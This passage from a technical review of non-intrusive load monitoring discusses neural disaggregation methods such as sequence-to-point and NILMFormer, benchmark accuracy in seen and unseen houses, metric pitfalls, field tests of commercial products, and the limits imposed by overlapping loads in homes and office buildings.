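Some networks output estimates for a whole window of the recording at once. As the window slides along, each moment falls inside many windows and receives many different estimates. Researchers usually average these, which blurs the sharp changes in power when an appliance switches on or off. The average also includes estimates from windows where the moment is at one end, with readings on only one side of it.

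Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence-to-point learning with neural networks for non-intrusive load monitoring*, avoid this by having the network estimate only the middle of each window. Their method works as follows for each appliance:

1. Take 599 consecutive readings of the total power. At one reading every six seconds, this is about an hour.
2. Rescale the readings by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The appliance's own readings go through the same process. For a kettle, the mean is 700 W and the standard deviation is 1,000 W, so 2,000 W becomes 1.3.
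3. Pass the window through a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the readings and combines what they find over several layers.
4. Take the network's single output as the appliance's power at the 300th reading, and convert it back to watts.
5. During training, compare this estimate with the appliance's own meter at that moment, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the error.
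6. Move the window along by one reading and repeat. Zeros fill the gaps at the beginning and end of the recording.

Every moment now gets exactly one estimate, based on about half an hour of readings on either side, so a live monitor using the same window would run about half an hour behind. The network must also run once for every reading, which takes a lot of computation for a company with long recordings from many customers.

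Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible sequence-to-point network fits the midpoint at least as well as the best possible whole-window network with the same architecture. A whole-window network's parameters must work for all 599 outputs together, so improving the fit at other points may worsen it at the midpoint. The proof applies to the best possible networks, which training doesn't always find. On UK-DALE, the whole-window network did better on the washing machine.

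The abstract reports an 84% improvement in one of the error measures, but most of this came from the network's architecture and training examples rather than from predicting the midpoint. Kelly and Knottenbelt's type of network had an average MAE of 93 W in this comparison. A whole-window network with Zhang and colleagues' own architecture and training examples reduced that to 18 W, and switching to the midpoint reduced it further to 15 W.

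Zhang and colleagues also found that their networks had learned, without instructions, to respond to sudden changes in power and to the typical power levels and running times of appliances. These are much the same features that Hart and others had built in by hand.

### What NILMFormer changes

The statistics of a household's total power change over time. A window from a summer afternoon may average 300 W, and one from a winter evening with electric heating may average several thousand. A network trained mostly on one kind of window can do badly on the other, even if the target appliance behaves in exactly the same way. Petralia and Charpentier (2025) designed *NILMFormer* to deal with this drift.

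Normalizing each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation can make very different loads look identical. Suppose a 2,000 W kettle runs for a tenth of a window in which everything else draws 300 W. The mean is 500 W and the standard deviation is 600 W, so the normalized readings are 3 while the kettle is on and −0.33 while it's off. Now suppose a 100 W lamp runs for a tenth of a window in which everything else draws 3,000 W. The mean is 3,010 W and the standard deviation is 30 W, so the normalized readings are again 3 and −0.33, and the network can't distinguish the kettle from the lamp.

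NILMFormer normalizes the window but keeps its mean and standard deviation as a separate input. Convolutional layers extract features from the normalized readings. The network combines these features with the two statistics and the date and time of each reading. The date and time are useful because people tend to run dishwashers after meals and charge cars at night. A transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of its input to any other, then processes the combined input.

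The output then needs converting back to watts. Restoring the original mean and standard deviation would give the wrong answer, because the appliance uses less power than the whole house. In the kettle example, multiplying by 600 and adding 500 would give 300 W while the kettle was off. NILMFormer instead calculates a new mean and standard deviation from the original ones, using a conversion that it learns during training:

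appliance power = network output × new standard deviation + new mean

With a new mean of 200 W and a standard deviation of 600 W, an output of −0.33 becomes 0 W and an output of 3 becomes 2,000 W.

Petralia and Charpentier tested each part of this design on four datasets. Plain normalization, which removes the statistics and restores the same ones at the end, did worse than no normalization. Keeping the statistics as an input and learning the conversion at the output each improved the results, and using both worked best. This supports their view that a window's power level is essential information, as Kelly and Knottenbelt had suspected ten years earlier.

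NILMFormer struggled with the refrigerator in UK-DALE. Petralia and Charpentier attribute this to the normalization, which removes the constant baseline that a refrigerator contributes to and so makes it hard to isolate. Any load that runs steadily for longer than the window presents a similar problem, because it raises the mean but leaves no edge in the readings. NILMFormer addresses changes in the statistics of the total power, but it does not help a network recognize a kind of appliance missing from its training data.

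The French electricity supplier EDF now uses NILMFormer in its consumption-monitoring service. Once a week, it runs a separate model for each appliance on half-hourly readings from about 3.6 million customers who have agreed to the analysis.

### The need for ground truth

A supervised method learns from examples with known answers, so it needs readings from the appliance meters that NILM is meant to avoid. Batra and colleagues call such data "costly and intrusive to collect" and think it unlikely to be available in a large-scale deployment. EDF recorded more than 350 French homes for an average of almost four years to build one of its datasets.

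A long recording doesn't make up for a small number of buildings. UK-DALE has hundreds of days of data, but Kelly and Knottenbelt could train their dishwasher network on only two houses. The dishwashers in both training houses heated water twice per cycle. The one in the test house sometimes heated it four times, and the autoencoder missed the first two entirely. Kelly and Knottenbelt concluded that networks would need examples from hundreds or thousands of different appliances.

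The recordings are also incomplete. *Ask for Any Appliance* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combined seven public datasets and found that the appliance measurements it used accounted for only 6 to 35% of the total power. In REFIT, a set of recordings from British homes, an average of 459 W was left unexplained. A network trained on such data can learn to find the metered appliances, but nobody can check how it divides the rest.

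For a data center, the equivalent of an appliance meter would be a record of which jobs ran on which machines and when. The operator would normally hold that record, so an outside verifier would need either the operator's cooperation or a method that works with fewer labels.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the need for ground truth, including creating synthetic data. Because the total is a sum, software can cut individual appliance runs out of real recordings and add them together in new combinations, with each appliance's share of the total already known. Kelly and Knottenbelt made half of their training examples this way. Each synthetic example had a 50% chance of including the target appliance and a 25% chance of including each of four others. Mixing synthetic and real examples seemed to help the networks in unfamiliar houses. However, random combinations leave out real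 habits, such as using the kettle and toaster within a few minutes of each other, and the individual runs still have to come from metered appliances.

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one set of data, often by retraining only part of it on a smaller set of new examples. *Transfer Learning for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2019) notes that researchers had tested sequence-to-point learning only within individual datasets. It considers transferring a trained network between appliances and between datasets.

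Pretraining uses recordings without labels, which are much easier to obtain. Kelly and Knottenbelt suggested it in 2015, and Wang and colleagues have since built a model based on it. They hid 40% of each of 645,000 sequences from the seven datasets and trained a network to fill in the missing parts, which requires no appliance labels. They then trained the network to find particular appliances. Where a home had no meter on an appliance, they left that appliance out of the calculation instead of treating its power as zero.

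The resulting model can use one network for different appliances. A user describes the appliance in words and can also supply recordings of similar appliances from other homes. The model then estimates the probability that the appliance is on at each moment and how much power it draws when on. A single model handled twelve combinations of appliance and dataset, and detected appliances almost as well as the best set of twelve specialized networks.

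Wang and colleagues measured how much unlabeled data can replace ground truth by leaving REFIT out of the training and then testing the model on it. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.29 with no REFIT data, 0.34 when its pretraining included unlabeled totals from REFIT homes, and 0.48 when it trained on REFIT's labels as well. The unlabeled data therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap between 0.29 and 0.48. Adding synthetic mixtures raised the score from 0.34 to 0.39 but made the model slightly worse on the datasets it had already trained on.

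The model scored lower on appliances that were missing from its training. For a microwave, a written description alone gave a score of 0.13, and ten example recordings raised it to 0.21. For a dishwasher, the score stayed near 0.06 with or without examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to cycle length. A microwave typically runs for about a minute, which fits inside one example, but the typical dishwasher cycle in REFIT lasts 69 minutes and an example from that dataset covers only 16.

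*Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (2025) proposes giving the task to a general-purpose language model without training it on power data. This could remove the need for labeled training examples, but researchers would still need ground truth to check the model's answers.

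## How accurate are these methods, and does accuracy survive a change of building?

NILM methods are often accurate in buildings that supplied their training data and much less accurate in other buildings. When NILMFormer estimated a washing machine's power, its error was 6% of a constant guess's error in the house where it trained and 46% in a different house. Accuracy in unseen buildings matters more for most uses, because a supplier or an outside verifier will seldom have labeled recordings from the building in question.

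Both figures come from the 2026 benchmark by Kuloor and colleagues, which compares recent methods under the same conditions.

### How the benchmark works

Kuloor and colleagues evaluated sixteen models, ranging from the denoising autoencoder of 2015 to NILMFormer. Their accuracy tables list fifteen neural networks and the constant-guess baseline. They allowed twenty attempts at choosing each model's settings and averaged the main results over three runs.

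The data come from three public collections of household recordings.

| Dataset | Country | Homes | Length of recordings | Unseen-building test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDD | United States | 6 | 3 to 19 days | Train on homes 1, 2 and 3, test on home 6 |
| UK-DALE | United Kingdom | 5 | 655 days | Train on homes 1 and 2, test on home 4 |
| REFIT | United Kingdom | 20 | 2 years | Train on homes 2 and 3, test on home 4 |

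In the easiest test, the models train on 30 days of data from home 1 of a dataset and then estimate appliance power in the same home for a separate week. The unseen-building test uses different homes from the same dataset, as shown in the table. In the hardest test, the models train on three American homes from REDD and then estimate appliance power in a British home from REFIT, or the reverse. The two countries differ in mains voltage, appliances and habits.

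The benchmark covers refrigerators, microwaves, kettles, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, though no single test includes all six. In the same-building test, Kuloor and colleagues ran every model on both one-minute and 15-minute readings.

### Errors in a familiar house and a new one

Errors in watts are hard to compare between houses, because one household may use an appliance far more than another. The table below therefore shows NILMFormer's MAE on UK-DALE next to that of a common reference, the constant guess, for the same house and appliance. The same-house figures are for one-minute readings.

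| Appliance | Same house | Unseen house | F1 in unseen house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 3.01 W against 49.44 W (6%) | 14.53 W against 31.88 W (46%) | 0.50 |
| Kettle | 5.75 W against 34.50 W (17%) | 11.67 W against 37.86 W (31%) | 0.68 |
| Refrigerator | 14.23 W against 42.91 W (33%) | 18.08 W against 43.60 W (41%) | 0.84 |
| Microwave | 4.72 W against 11.21 W (42%) | 17.39 W against 22.96 W (76%) | 0.10 |

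Accuracy fell for all four appliances, but by very different amounts. It fell little for the refrigerator, probably because most refrigerators cycle on and off in a similar way. The washing machine went from the best result to one of the worst. The microwave's error in watts nearly quadrupled, but part of that increase came from the test house, where the constant guess's error also doubled.

Other networks did slightly better than NILMFormer on three of these appliances in the unseen house, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. The lowest errors were 17.96 W for the refrigerator, 10.05 W for the kettle and 16.18 W for the microwave.

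A new house is harder for several reasons. *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency* (2026) lists differences in the target appliance, in the other appliances running alongside it, and in when and for how long people use them. Anything a network learned about these from its training houses can be wrong in a new one.

### How a low error can hide a complete failure

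Comparing a model's error with the constant guess's doesn't always work. On REDD, this comparison makes NILMFormer appear much more accurate in the unseen house than in the familiar one. Its washing machine error is 54% of the constant guess's in the familiar house and 9% in the unseen one, and its dishwasher error is 25% and 6%, respectively.

The network seems to do better on an unfamiliar dishwasher than on the one it trained on, more likely because these machines hardly ran during the test than because it recognizes them better. The constant guess is an average from the training houses, so if an appliance is nearly always off, that guess is wrong at almost every reading. A network that predicts almost no power use will then look excellent by comparison. Kuloor and colleagues give no F1 scores for this test, so we can't check this explanation directly.

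They do give F1 scores for REFIT, where the washing machine shows the same pattern. In the unseen house, NILMFormer had an MAE of 2.13 W, again 9% of the constant guess's 22.80 W. Its F1 was 0.00, and none of the fourteen networks in this test scored above 0.01.

For example, suppose that washing machines in the training houses average 21 W over time, but the one in the test house draws 2,000 W for only ten minutes a week, an average of about 2 W. A method that always predicts zero has an MAE of about 2 W, while one that always predicts 21 W has an MAE of about 23 W. These numbers are close to the benchmark's, yet the method with the lower error never detects the machine.

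Kuloor and colleagues conclude that networks can approximate a washing machine's average power while failing to find its cycles. That may be true, but the test house could also have contributed to the failure. Ombiro (2026), in *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, examined all twenty REFIT homes and found that home 4 has two washing machines. If the benchmark scored only one, correctly detecting the other would count as a false positive. Ombiro's methods had F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.66 for washing machines across many unseen REFIT homes, although with different rules for when a machine counts as on. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about washing machines in general.

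### How well the networks recognize appliances in new buildings

The next table gives the average F1 over the appliances in each test and includes the best network from each of the three tests. WindowGRU is a small recurrent network, and TCN is a convolutional network that spaces out its pattern detectors to cover a longer stretch of readings.

| Method | UK-DALE, unseen house | REFIT, unseen house | Trained on REDD, tested on REFIT |
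|---|---|---|---|
| NILMFormer | **0.53** | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| WindowGRU | 0.33 | **0.34** | 0.20 |
| TCN | 0.34 | 0.28 | **0.40** |
| Constant guess | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The best scores are low, and no network scored best in more than one test. NILMFormer led clearly on UK-DALE but was barely better than the constant guess on REFIT, so the UK-DALE results would have been a bad basis for choosing a method for the REFIT house. Larger networks don't seem to do much better. In the transfer from REDD to REFIT, TCN scored 0.40 with about 69,000 parameters, while the largest network scored 0.34 with almost 5 million.

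A constant guess can have an F1 score above zero. If the guess is above the threshold, the appliance is counted as on at every reading. Recall is then 1, and precision is the share of time that the appliance is really on. The constant guess had an F1 of 0.60 for the refrigerator on UK-DALE, which means the refrigerator was on about 43% of the time. A network with an F1 of 0.65 for that refrigerator has therefore learned very little.

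The best score was higher for the transfer from REDD to REFIT than for the unseen REFIT house, but the two tests cover different appliances, so this doesn't show that changing countries is easier. The cross-country test includes the refrigerator, for which even the constant guess scored 0.54, and leaves out the kettle, microwave and television. Six of the fourteen networks had a lower average F1 than the constant guess.

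Dishwashers were especially hard in that transfer. Thirteen networks had errors between 61 and 64 W, compared with 72 W for the constant guess, and ten had an F1 of 0.02 or less. The network with the highest F1 for the dishwasher, 0.31, also had by far the highest error, at almost 100 W. Across all three appliances, the network with the lowest average error had the lowest average F1.

Relative to the constant guess, the networks did better when trained on REFIT and tested on the American home than in the other direction, although Kuloor and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as symmetric. The lowest average error was 47% of the constant guess's error in the first direction and 71% in the other. The test homes also differed, so either the training data or the homes could explain the difference.

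### The television

The television is the only appliance in the benchmark whose power varies continuously with what it is doing, in this case with the picture on the screen. Kuloor and colleagues plotted NILMFormer's estimates against the real power of two REFIT televisions over several days. The estimates followed the television's irregular ups and downs in the house NILMFormer was trained on, but in the other house they missed the spikes and did not follow the changes.

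They conclude that the network had memorized one television's electrical signature instead of learning what televisions have in common. The plots cover just one network and two televisions, but the scores also support this conclusion. In the unseen house, NILMFormer's error was 93% of the constant guess's, and its F1 of 0.19 was well below the constant guess's 0.45. The best of the other networks had an F1 of 0.56, and six of the fourteen did no better than the constant guess. These results are discouraging for recognizing computers, since their power also depends on what they are doing.

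Wang and colleagues found a related problem with their model in which the user names the appliance in writing. When they left a whole dataset out of training, the model underestimated power in nearly every group of test homes. About a quarter of the remaining error in watts came from getting the overall scale wrong for a household. They concluded that the pattern of an appliance's use transfers better than its power level.

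Their model did better on datasets it had trained on, with an F1 of 0.556 for detecting appliance runs across twelve combinations of appliance and dataset. This score is more lenient than the benchmark's because a run counts as found if the model flags any window that overlaps it. Some of the test recordings also came from homes the model had trained on, though from different periods. Even so, while an appliance was running, the model's estimate of the appliance's power was off by 252 W on average.

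### What 15-minute readings lose

Kuloor and colleagues tested 15-minute readings in the same-building setting, so the accuracy losses below don't include any loss from moving to a new house. The table gives NILMFormer's error on UK-DALE as a percentage of the error from the constant guess.

| Appliance | One-minute readings | 15-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 6% | 18% |
| Kettle | 17% | 64% |
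| Microwave | 42% | 68% |
| Refrigerator | 33% | 76% |

Averaging removes the sharp edges that convolutional networks rely on, which is especially damaging for a short burst like the kettle's. Accuracy drops less for the washing machine because its cycle spans several readings. NILMFormer can also use the time of day and a long stretch of surrounding readings when the shape of the signal is unclear.

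With readings averaged over 15 minutes, the method's error for the refrigerator rose from 14 to 24 W. The constant guess's error fell from 43 to 32 W, because averaging mixes the refrigerator's on and off periods and moves its readings closer to their mean. The method therefore lost more of its advantage over the constant guess than the 10 W increase in its own error suggests.

Coarser data did not hurt every network. One network has a separate branch that detects whether the appliance is on, and its error on the REDD microwave fell from 17 to 10 W with 15-minute readings. On UK-DALE, a network built around discrete appliance states was more accurate than NILMFormer on 15-minute readings for the refrigerator, microwave and kettle.

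Taking readings more than once a minute can also improve accuracy. *Review on Deep Neural Networks Applied to Low-Frequency NILM* (Huber, Calatroni and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of televisions, washing machines and rice cookers. Recognizing when these appliances were on, without losing performance, required at least one reading a second, and estimating their energy use required three a second. In another study, results for washing machines were dramatically worse with a reading every minute than with one every ten seconds, while results for dishwashers were about the same.

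A third study concluded that a reading every 30 seconds might be enough. But it kept the number of readings in each window fixed, so slower sampling also gave the network a longer stretch of the signal. The benefit of longer windows could have hidden some of the harm from slower sampling.

### Why many papers report higher scores

The benchmark's F1 scores are lower than those in much of the published research. Huber and colleagues collected results for unseen houses and found scores above 0.70 for each of five common appliances. Ombiro cites neural networks with published scores of 0.78 to 0.91 on REFIT. Better methods may explain some of the difference, but how researchers set up their tests explains much of it.

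Huber and colleagues listed 99 papers on neural networks for NILM up to November 2020, and about half of them tested only in houses that had also supplied training data. Such a test can show that a method recognizes the dishwasher it was trained on, but not whether it would recognize a different one in another house.

Ombiro measured how much difference this makes. He used older machine-learning methods, such as decision trees, to decide at each reading whether an appliance was on. One test mixed readings from all the homes and split them at random, so the same homes appeared in both training and testing. The other held out three or four homes at a time for testing. The table gives the results for the methods that did best in the mixed test.

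| Appliance | F1, shared homes | F1, unseen homes | Lowest and highest group of unseen homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.58 |
| Washing machine | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Kettle | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Dishwasher | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Microwave | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.31 |

The method's recall for the dishwasher fell from 0.38 to 0.16 in new homes, where it missed about five in six of the readings taken while the dishwasher was on. Ombiro suspects that the method had learned when the training households usually ran their dishwashers.

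A mixed test can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. For all five appliances, the version that did best on shared homes was not the best on unseen homes. When Ombiro chose methods by testing them on held-out homes within the training set, the dishwasher's score in new homes rose by 0.11, but the average gain across all appliances was small.

Artificially clean totals also raise scores. Some researchers add up the readings from the metered appliances and treat the sum as the household's total, which leaves out the large share of electricity that unmetered appliances use in real homes. Huber and colleagues consider this a laboratory setting suitable for a basic assessment.

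Ombiro gives an example of how much the setup can affect accuracy. A neural network by Tanoni and colleagues had an F1 of 0.63 on three REFIT homes that it had not trained on. When Pirnat and colleagues ran the same design on clean totals synthesized from measurements, it scored 0.83. The labels and the method of averaging also differed, so the clean totals can't explain all of the increase.

Measured accuracy also depends on which appliances are tested. In Ombiro's experiment with 270 combinations of method and settings, the appliance explained 38% of the variation in F1 and the type of model only 8%. Papers that test on refrigerators and kettles will tend to report better results than papers that test on microwaves, whichever method they use. Even Kuloor and colleagues chose common appliances with reasonably clean, consistently labeled signals.

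Averages can hide weak results in a similar way. When each appliance is weighted by how often it is on, the refrigerator dominates the average because it runs much more than the others. In Ombiro's data, it accounted for 79% of all "on" readings. The weighted F1 in unseen homes was 0.45, while the plain average over the five appliances was 0.36.

Some papers report accuracy, the share of all readings classified correctly, instead of F1. Two of Ombiro's methods never correctly detected the microwave but were still 99.6% accurate. Nalmpantis and Vrakas cite a widely used requirement that household systems should be at least 80 to 90% accurate, but the requirement doesn't specify which measure to use, so a method could meet it without detecting anything.

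Ombiro also trained a small convolutional network under the strict test. After he tuned its decision threshold on separate homes, its weighted F1 was 0.50, well below the published 0.78 to 0.91. He did not test the strongest published designs this way, so it is unclear how much of their advantage would remain.

### Limits of the benchmark

The benchmark's main weakness is that each test uses a single house. Ombiro's results suggest that this matters a great deal. F1 for the kettle ranged from 0.23 to 0.59 depending on which group of homes he tested, and the choice of homes explained about six times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. Some of the benchmark's rankings could easily change with a different test house.

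REFIT's home 4 looks like a particularly unfortunate choice. It has two washing machines, and Ombiro found that its kettle channel exceeded 2,000 W only 0.004% of the time, compared with a median of 0.71% across the homes with a kettle meter.

Kuloor and colleagues acknowledge the problem of fixed splits. They would have preferred to rotate the test house, but the recordings from the REDD homes have gaps and do not all cover the same dates. The amount of computation was another obstacle, since they ran 576 combinations of model, dataset, resolution and appliance three times each. They also left out Pecan Street, which has more than 1,000 buildings, because the full dataset isn't freely available.

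The benchmark reports F1 only for unseen buildings, so it can't show how much worse the networks recognize appliances there than in the training house. That makes Ombiro's comparison a useful complement, even though it uses simpler methods and only one dataset.

All the homes in the benchmark are in the United Kingdom or the United States. The benchmark excludes electric vehicle chargers, heat pumps and solar inverters because good public recordings of them are scarce. These are among the largest loads in a modern home, which might make them easier to recognize, but their varying power might make them harder. The benchmark uses stored recordings, so it doesn't test whether a method would keep working as a household changes over months or years.

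### Tests of commercial products

Companies were selling NILM products to utilities and homeowners by the early 2010s, but buyers had little independent evidence about them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, looked for an accepted way to measure the products' accuracy and found none. PNNL's *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Assessment* therefore proposed its own test procedure. PNNL and the Northwest Energy Efficiency Alliance acquired six products to try in unoccupied test homes and in occupied homes.

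The Electric Power Research Institute, which had funded Hart's work, set up a mock home in its Tennessee laboratory. According to Greentech Media's *Putting Energy Disaggregation Tech to the Test*, it tested four products against separate meters on 57 loads, from air conditioning to phone chargers. A laboratory can meter every load, but it can't easily reproduce how a family uses them. *Load Disaggregation Technologies*, by Mayhorn, Sullivan and colleagues, reviewed the field and laboratory tests of the time and identified what a test needs for its results to reflect performance in real homes.

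A more recent field test suggests that the products still had serious problems. In *A Field Study of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring Devices*, Mayhorn, Butzbaugh and Meier (2023) installed one state-of-the-art product in eight homes under normal living conditions. They scored how well it identified particular loads and how accurately it estimated energy use, and they had to develop a procedure for handling loads it had mislabeled.

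The product typically missed two or more appliances in a home, including large ones. Across the eight homes, it failed to detect at least two clothes dryers, two furnace fans and two air conditioners. Its results were poor for cooking equipment, furnace fans, clothes washers and dishwashers. It did detect the dishwasher in every home where the researchers could check, so detecting a dishwasher was evidently much easier than estimating how much electricity it used.

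## Why do overlapping loads defeat the meter, and are large buildings harder?

Overlapping loads cause three problems. Different combinations of loads can add up to the same total, two loads can switch at almost the same moment, and the fluctuations of a large load can hide a small one. All three tend to be worse in offices and factories than in homes, although some large machines are easy to pick out.

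### Different combinations with the same total

Ten loads that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A meter that resolves 10 W over a range of 5,000 W has only about 500 possible readings, so some combinations must produce the same reading, and software can't distinguish them from that reading alone. Twenty such loads have more than a million combinations, or about 2,000 per reading on average. Ten loads with three states each have 59,049 combinations.

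Pöchacker, Egarter and Elmenreich (2015), in *Proficiency of Power Values for Load Disaggregation*, calculated how much information about which devices are on is lost when even a perfect meter measures only their total power. They compared two sets of ten on/off devices with similar combined power. In one, the devices draw 5, 10, 15 W and so on up to 50 W. In the other, each device draws roughly 1.7 times as much as the one before, from 1 W to 117 W. If all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, specifying which devices are on takes 10 bits of information.

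| Devices | Average combinations per possible total | Most combinations sharing one total | Information in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, 5 to 50 W | 18.3 | 40 | 5.33 of 10 bits |
| Increasing by a factor of about 1.7, 1 to 117 W | 3.6 | 8 | 8.04 of 10 bits |

Every total would match only one combination of devices if each device drew exactly twice as much power as the next smallest, but nobody equips a building this way. If the smallest load were a 10 W lamp, the tenth would have to draw 5,120 W.

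In practice, some combinations are much more likely than others. If each evenly spaced device ran a tenth of the time, independently of the others, a total of 15 W would be nine times as likely to come from the 15 W device alone as from the 5 W and 10 W devices together. Homes benefit because most appliances are usually off, and factories where most machines are nearly always on benefit too. The advantage disappears only when each device runs about half the time, because the two explanations are then about equally likely.

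Real readings also fluctuate, so software can confuse combinations whose totals are merely close. Egarter, Pöchacker and Elmenreich (2015), in *Complexity of Power Draws for Load Disaggregation*, proposed a score for how easily a combination can be confused with others. They represent each combination by a bell curve centered on its expected total, then add up that curve's overlap with every combination's curve, including its own. A combination scores about 1 if no other combination has a similar total, and about 2 if one other has the same total and the rest are not close.

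In one of their examples, three appliances draw 10, 20 and 35 W. The first two together draw 30 W, close to the third's 35 W. Under their formula, the 30 W combination scores about 1.01 if the readings have a standard deviation of 1 W, but about 2.1 if it is 5 W.

Identical loads, like Hart's two equal stove burners, are the extreme case. Ten of them can produce only eleven different totals, and when five are on, the total is the same for all 252 possible sets of five.

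Timing removes much of this ambiguity. If the software has a record of which of ten loads are on, and only one of them switches, there are ten possible explanations instead of 1,024. The evenly spaced devices would then be easy to distinguish, because each produces a step of a different size. But this only works if the steps occur one at a time.

### Events that coincide

A simple estimate shows how quickly coincidences become common. Suppose, purely for illustration, that events occur at random at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance that another event follows within *w* seconds of a given one is then

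1 − exp(−*λw* / 86,400)

where *λ* is the number of events a day and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Events a day | Another within 5 seconds | Within 1 second | Within 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 11% | 1.2% |

At 100 events a day, a method can safely assume that loads switch one at a time. If the method needs five clear seconds after each event, that assumption would fail almost half the time at 10,000 events a day. Real events cluster in busy periods, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

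Faster sampling separates more of these events, but not those closer together than the time a load takes to settle after switching, which Hart found could be ten seconds for a refrigerator. It also helps less when a timer or controller starts several machines together. However, simultaneous switching makes the group as a whole more visible, which matters for detecting synchronized processors.

### Small loads behind large fluctuations

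Suppose a 50 W lamp comes on while a ventilation fan's power fluctuates by several hundred watts. The lamp adds a 50 W step, but the fan also makes many changes of that size. A more accurate meter wouldn't help, because the fan's fluctuations are real changes in power. Adding more loads usually adds more fluctuation, though independent fluctuations partly cancel out.

Whether software can pick out the lamp depends on how long the lamp stays on and how well the software can predict the rest of the load. *Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring* (Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2013) shows how to calculate the best that any algorithm could do.

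### A limit on every algorithm

Dong and colleagues start with two scenarios, such as a toaster turning on or staying off, and calculate how often an algorithm could correctly identify which one occurred. They assume that the total is the sum of the devices' power. They also assume that the probability of each scenario before anyone looks at the meter is known, as is the probability of every possible recording under each scenario. The best rule is then to choose the more probable scenario given the recording. No algorithm can be right more often, so this rule's success rate is the upper limit.

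The limit has a simple form when the two scenarios are equally likely and each produces a fixed pattern of power plus random noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one reading to the next, then

highest possible success rate = Φ(*d* / 2*σ*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The distance *d* between the two patterns is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For a load that adds a constant *Δ* watts over *T* readings, *d* is *Δ*√*T*.

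For a 50 W lamp in noise with a standard deviation of 500 W, a single reading can show whether the lamp is on with at most 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit rises to 69% with 100 readings and 98% with 1,600. In principle, then, software can detect a small load behind much larger fluctuations if the load stays on long enough.

In practice, the gain is likely to be smaller because fluctuations aren't independent. A fan drawing 500 W more than usual will probably still be doing so a second later, so the next reading adds little new information. Dong and colleagues' full formula accounts for such correlations, but using it requires knowing what they are.

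The theory depends on the number of devices only through their summed power, so it sets no maximum number of appliances for NILM. Another device with perfectly predictable power would raise both patterns equally and leave the limit unchanged. An unpredictable device would add noise and usually lower the limit. The number of devices matters more when identifying every load, because the algorithm then has to choose among many scenarios. *Energy Disaggregation via Adaptive Filtering* (2013), by the same group, notes that recovering each device's power requires additional assumptions about the signals and the number of devices.

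A low limit shows that a task is hopeless, but a high one doesn't show that any existing method can do it, because reaching the limit requires an exact model of everything in the building, which nobody has. In this simple case, the limit is above 50% whenever two scenarios produce different patterns, even if the difference is tiny.

To test the theory on real signals, Dong and colleagues recorded the current of several household devices 12 times a second. A toaster was easy to distinguish from no device at all, even with a lot of noise. Distinguishing a toaster from a kettle required noise variance orders of magnitude lower. When they fixed the noise and reduced the sampling to one reading every five seconds, even the best possible algorithm barely did better than guessing.

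Part of that loss comes from throwing away 59 of every 60 readings. Averaging all 60 would have kept more of the information. The toaster and kettle also ran for exactly the same length of time, so duration could not help tell them apart, as it often would in real use.

### What reactive power adds

Recording reactive power as well gives the software two totals to match instead of one. If the meter in the counting example could also distinguish 100 levels of reactive power, it would have up to 50,000 pairs of readings for the 1,024 combinations. Some combinations could still share a pair, because plain heaters all have almost no reactive power and identical machines produce the same readings.

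This extra measurement, reactive power, may be more useful in factories than in homes. Tanoni, Principi and Squartini (2024) reviewed research on industrial sites in *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring in industrial settings*. They found that the ratio of reactive to real energy in two factory datasets was three times that of a home. They also describe a brick factory whose machines drew similar real power but different reactive power, so using both measurements improved the results. When machines match on both, the energy of their start-up surges can sometimes distinguish them, but this requires much faster sampling.

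### Offices and campuses

*A comparison of non-intrusive load monitoring methods for commercial and residential buildings* (Batra, Parson and colleagues, 2014) tested household methods on a university campus in Delhi. More than 200 meters on the campus take readings every 30 seconds on transformers, buildings, floors and large machines. Many of its buildings resemble offices, where air conditioning and computers use most of the electricity.

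They counted an event whenever the power changed by more than 100 W between two readings. At that sampling rate, a meter can record at most about 2,880 events a day. The last column shows how close each place came to that maximum.

| Place | Median events a day | Share of intervals with an event |
|---|---|---|
| Campus transformer 1 | 2,444 | 85% |
| Academic building | 2,050.5 | 71% |
| Academic building, ground floor | 1,263 | 44% |
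| Library building | 753 | 26% |
| Academic building, second floor | 184.5 | 6% |
| Six American homes | 18.5 to 91 | 0.6 to 3% |

The academic building had between 23 and 111 times as many events as the homes. The real difference could be larger, because the meter counts all loads that switch within the same 30 seconds as one event. If all the events came from loads switching at random, about half of the academic building's intervals with an event would contain at least two switches.

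Raising the threshold from 100 to 5,000 W cut the academic building's median from 2,050 events a day to 222. But the detector then misses any load that adds less than 5,000 W when it switches on, so the threshold has to suit the loads of interest.

Many of the small changes come from variable-speed drives, which adjust a motor's speed to match demand. A fan with one slows down as a room approaches the right temperature, so its power draw varies continuously instead of staying at a fixed level. Batra and colleagues describe an earlier study of a test building where such fans took several minutes to start, and the study's method could not detect them. Homes also have continuously variable loads, such as laptops, but few of them use much electricity, while in the campus buildings they are among the largest loads.

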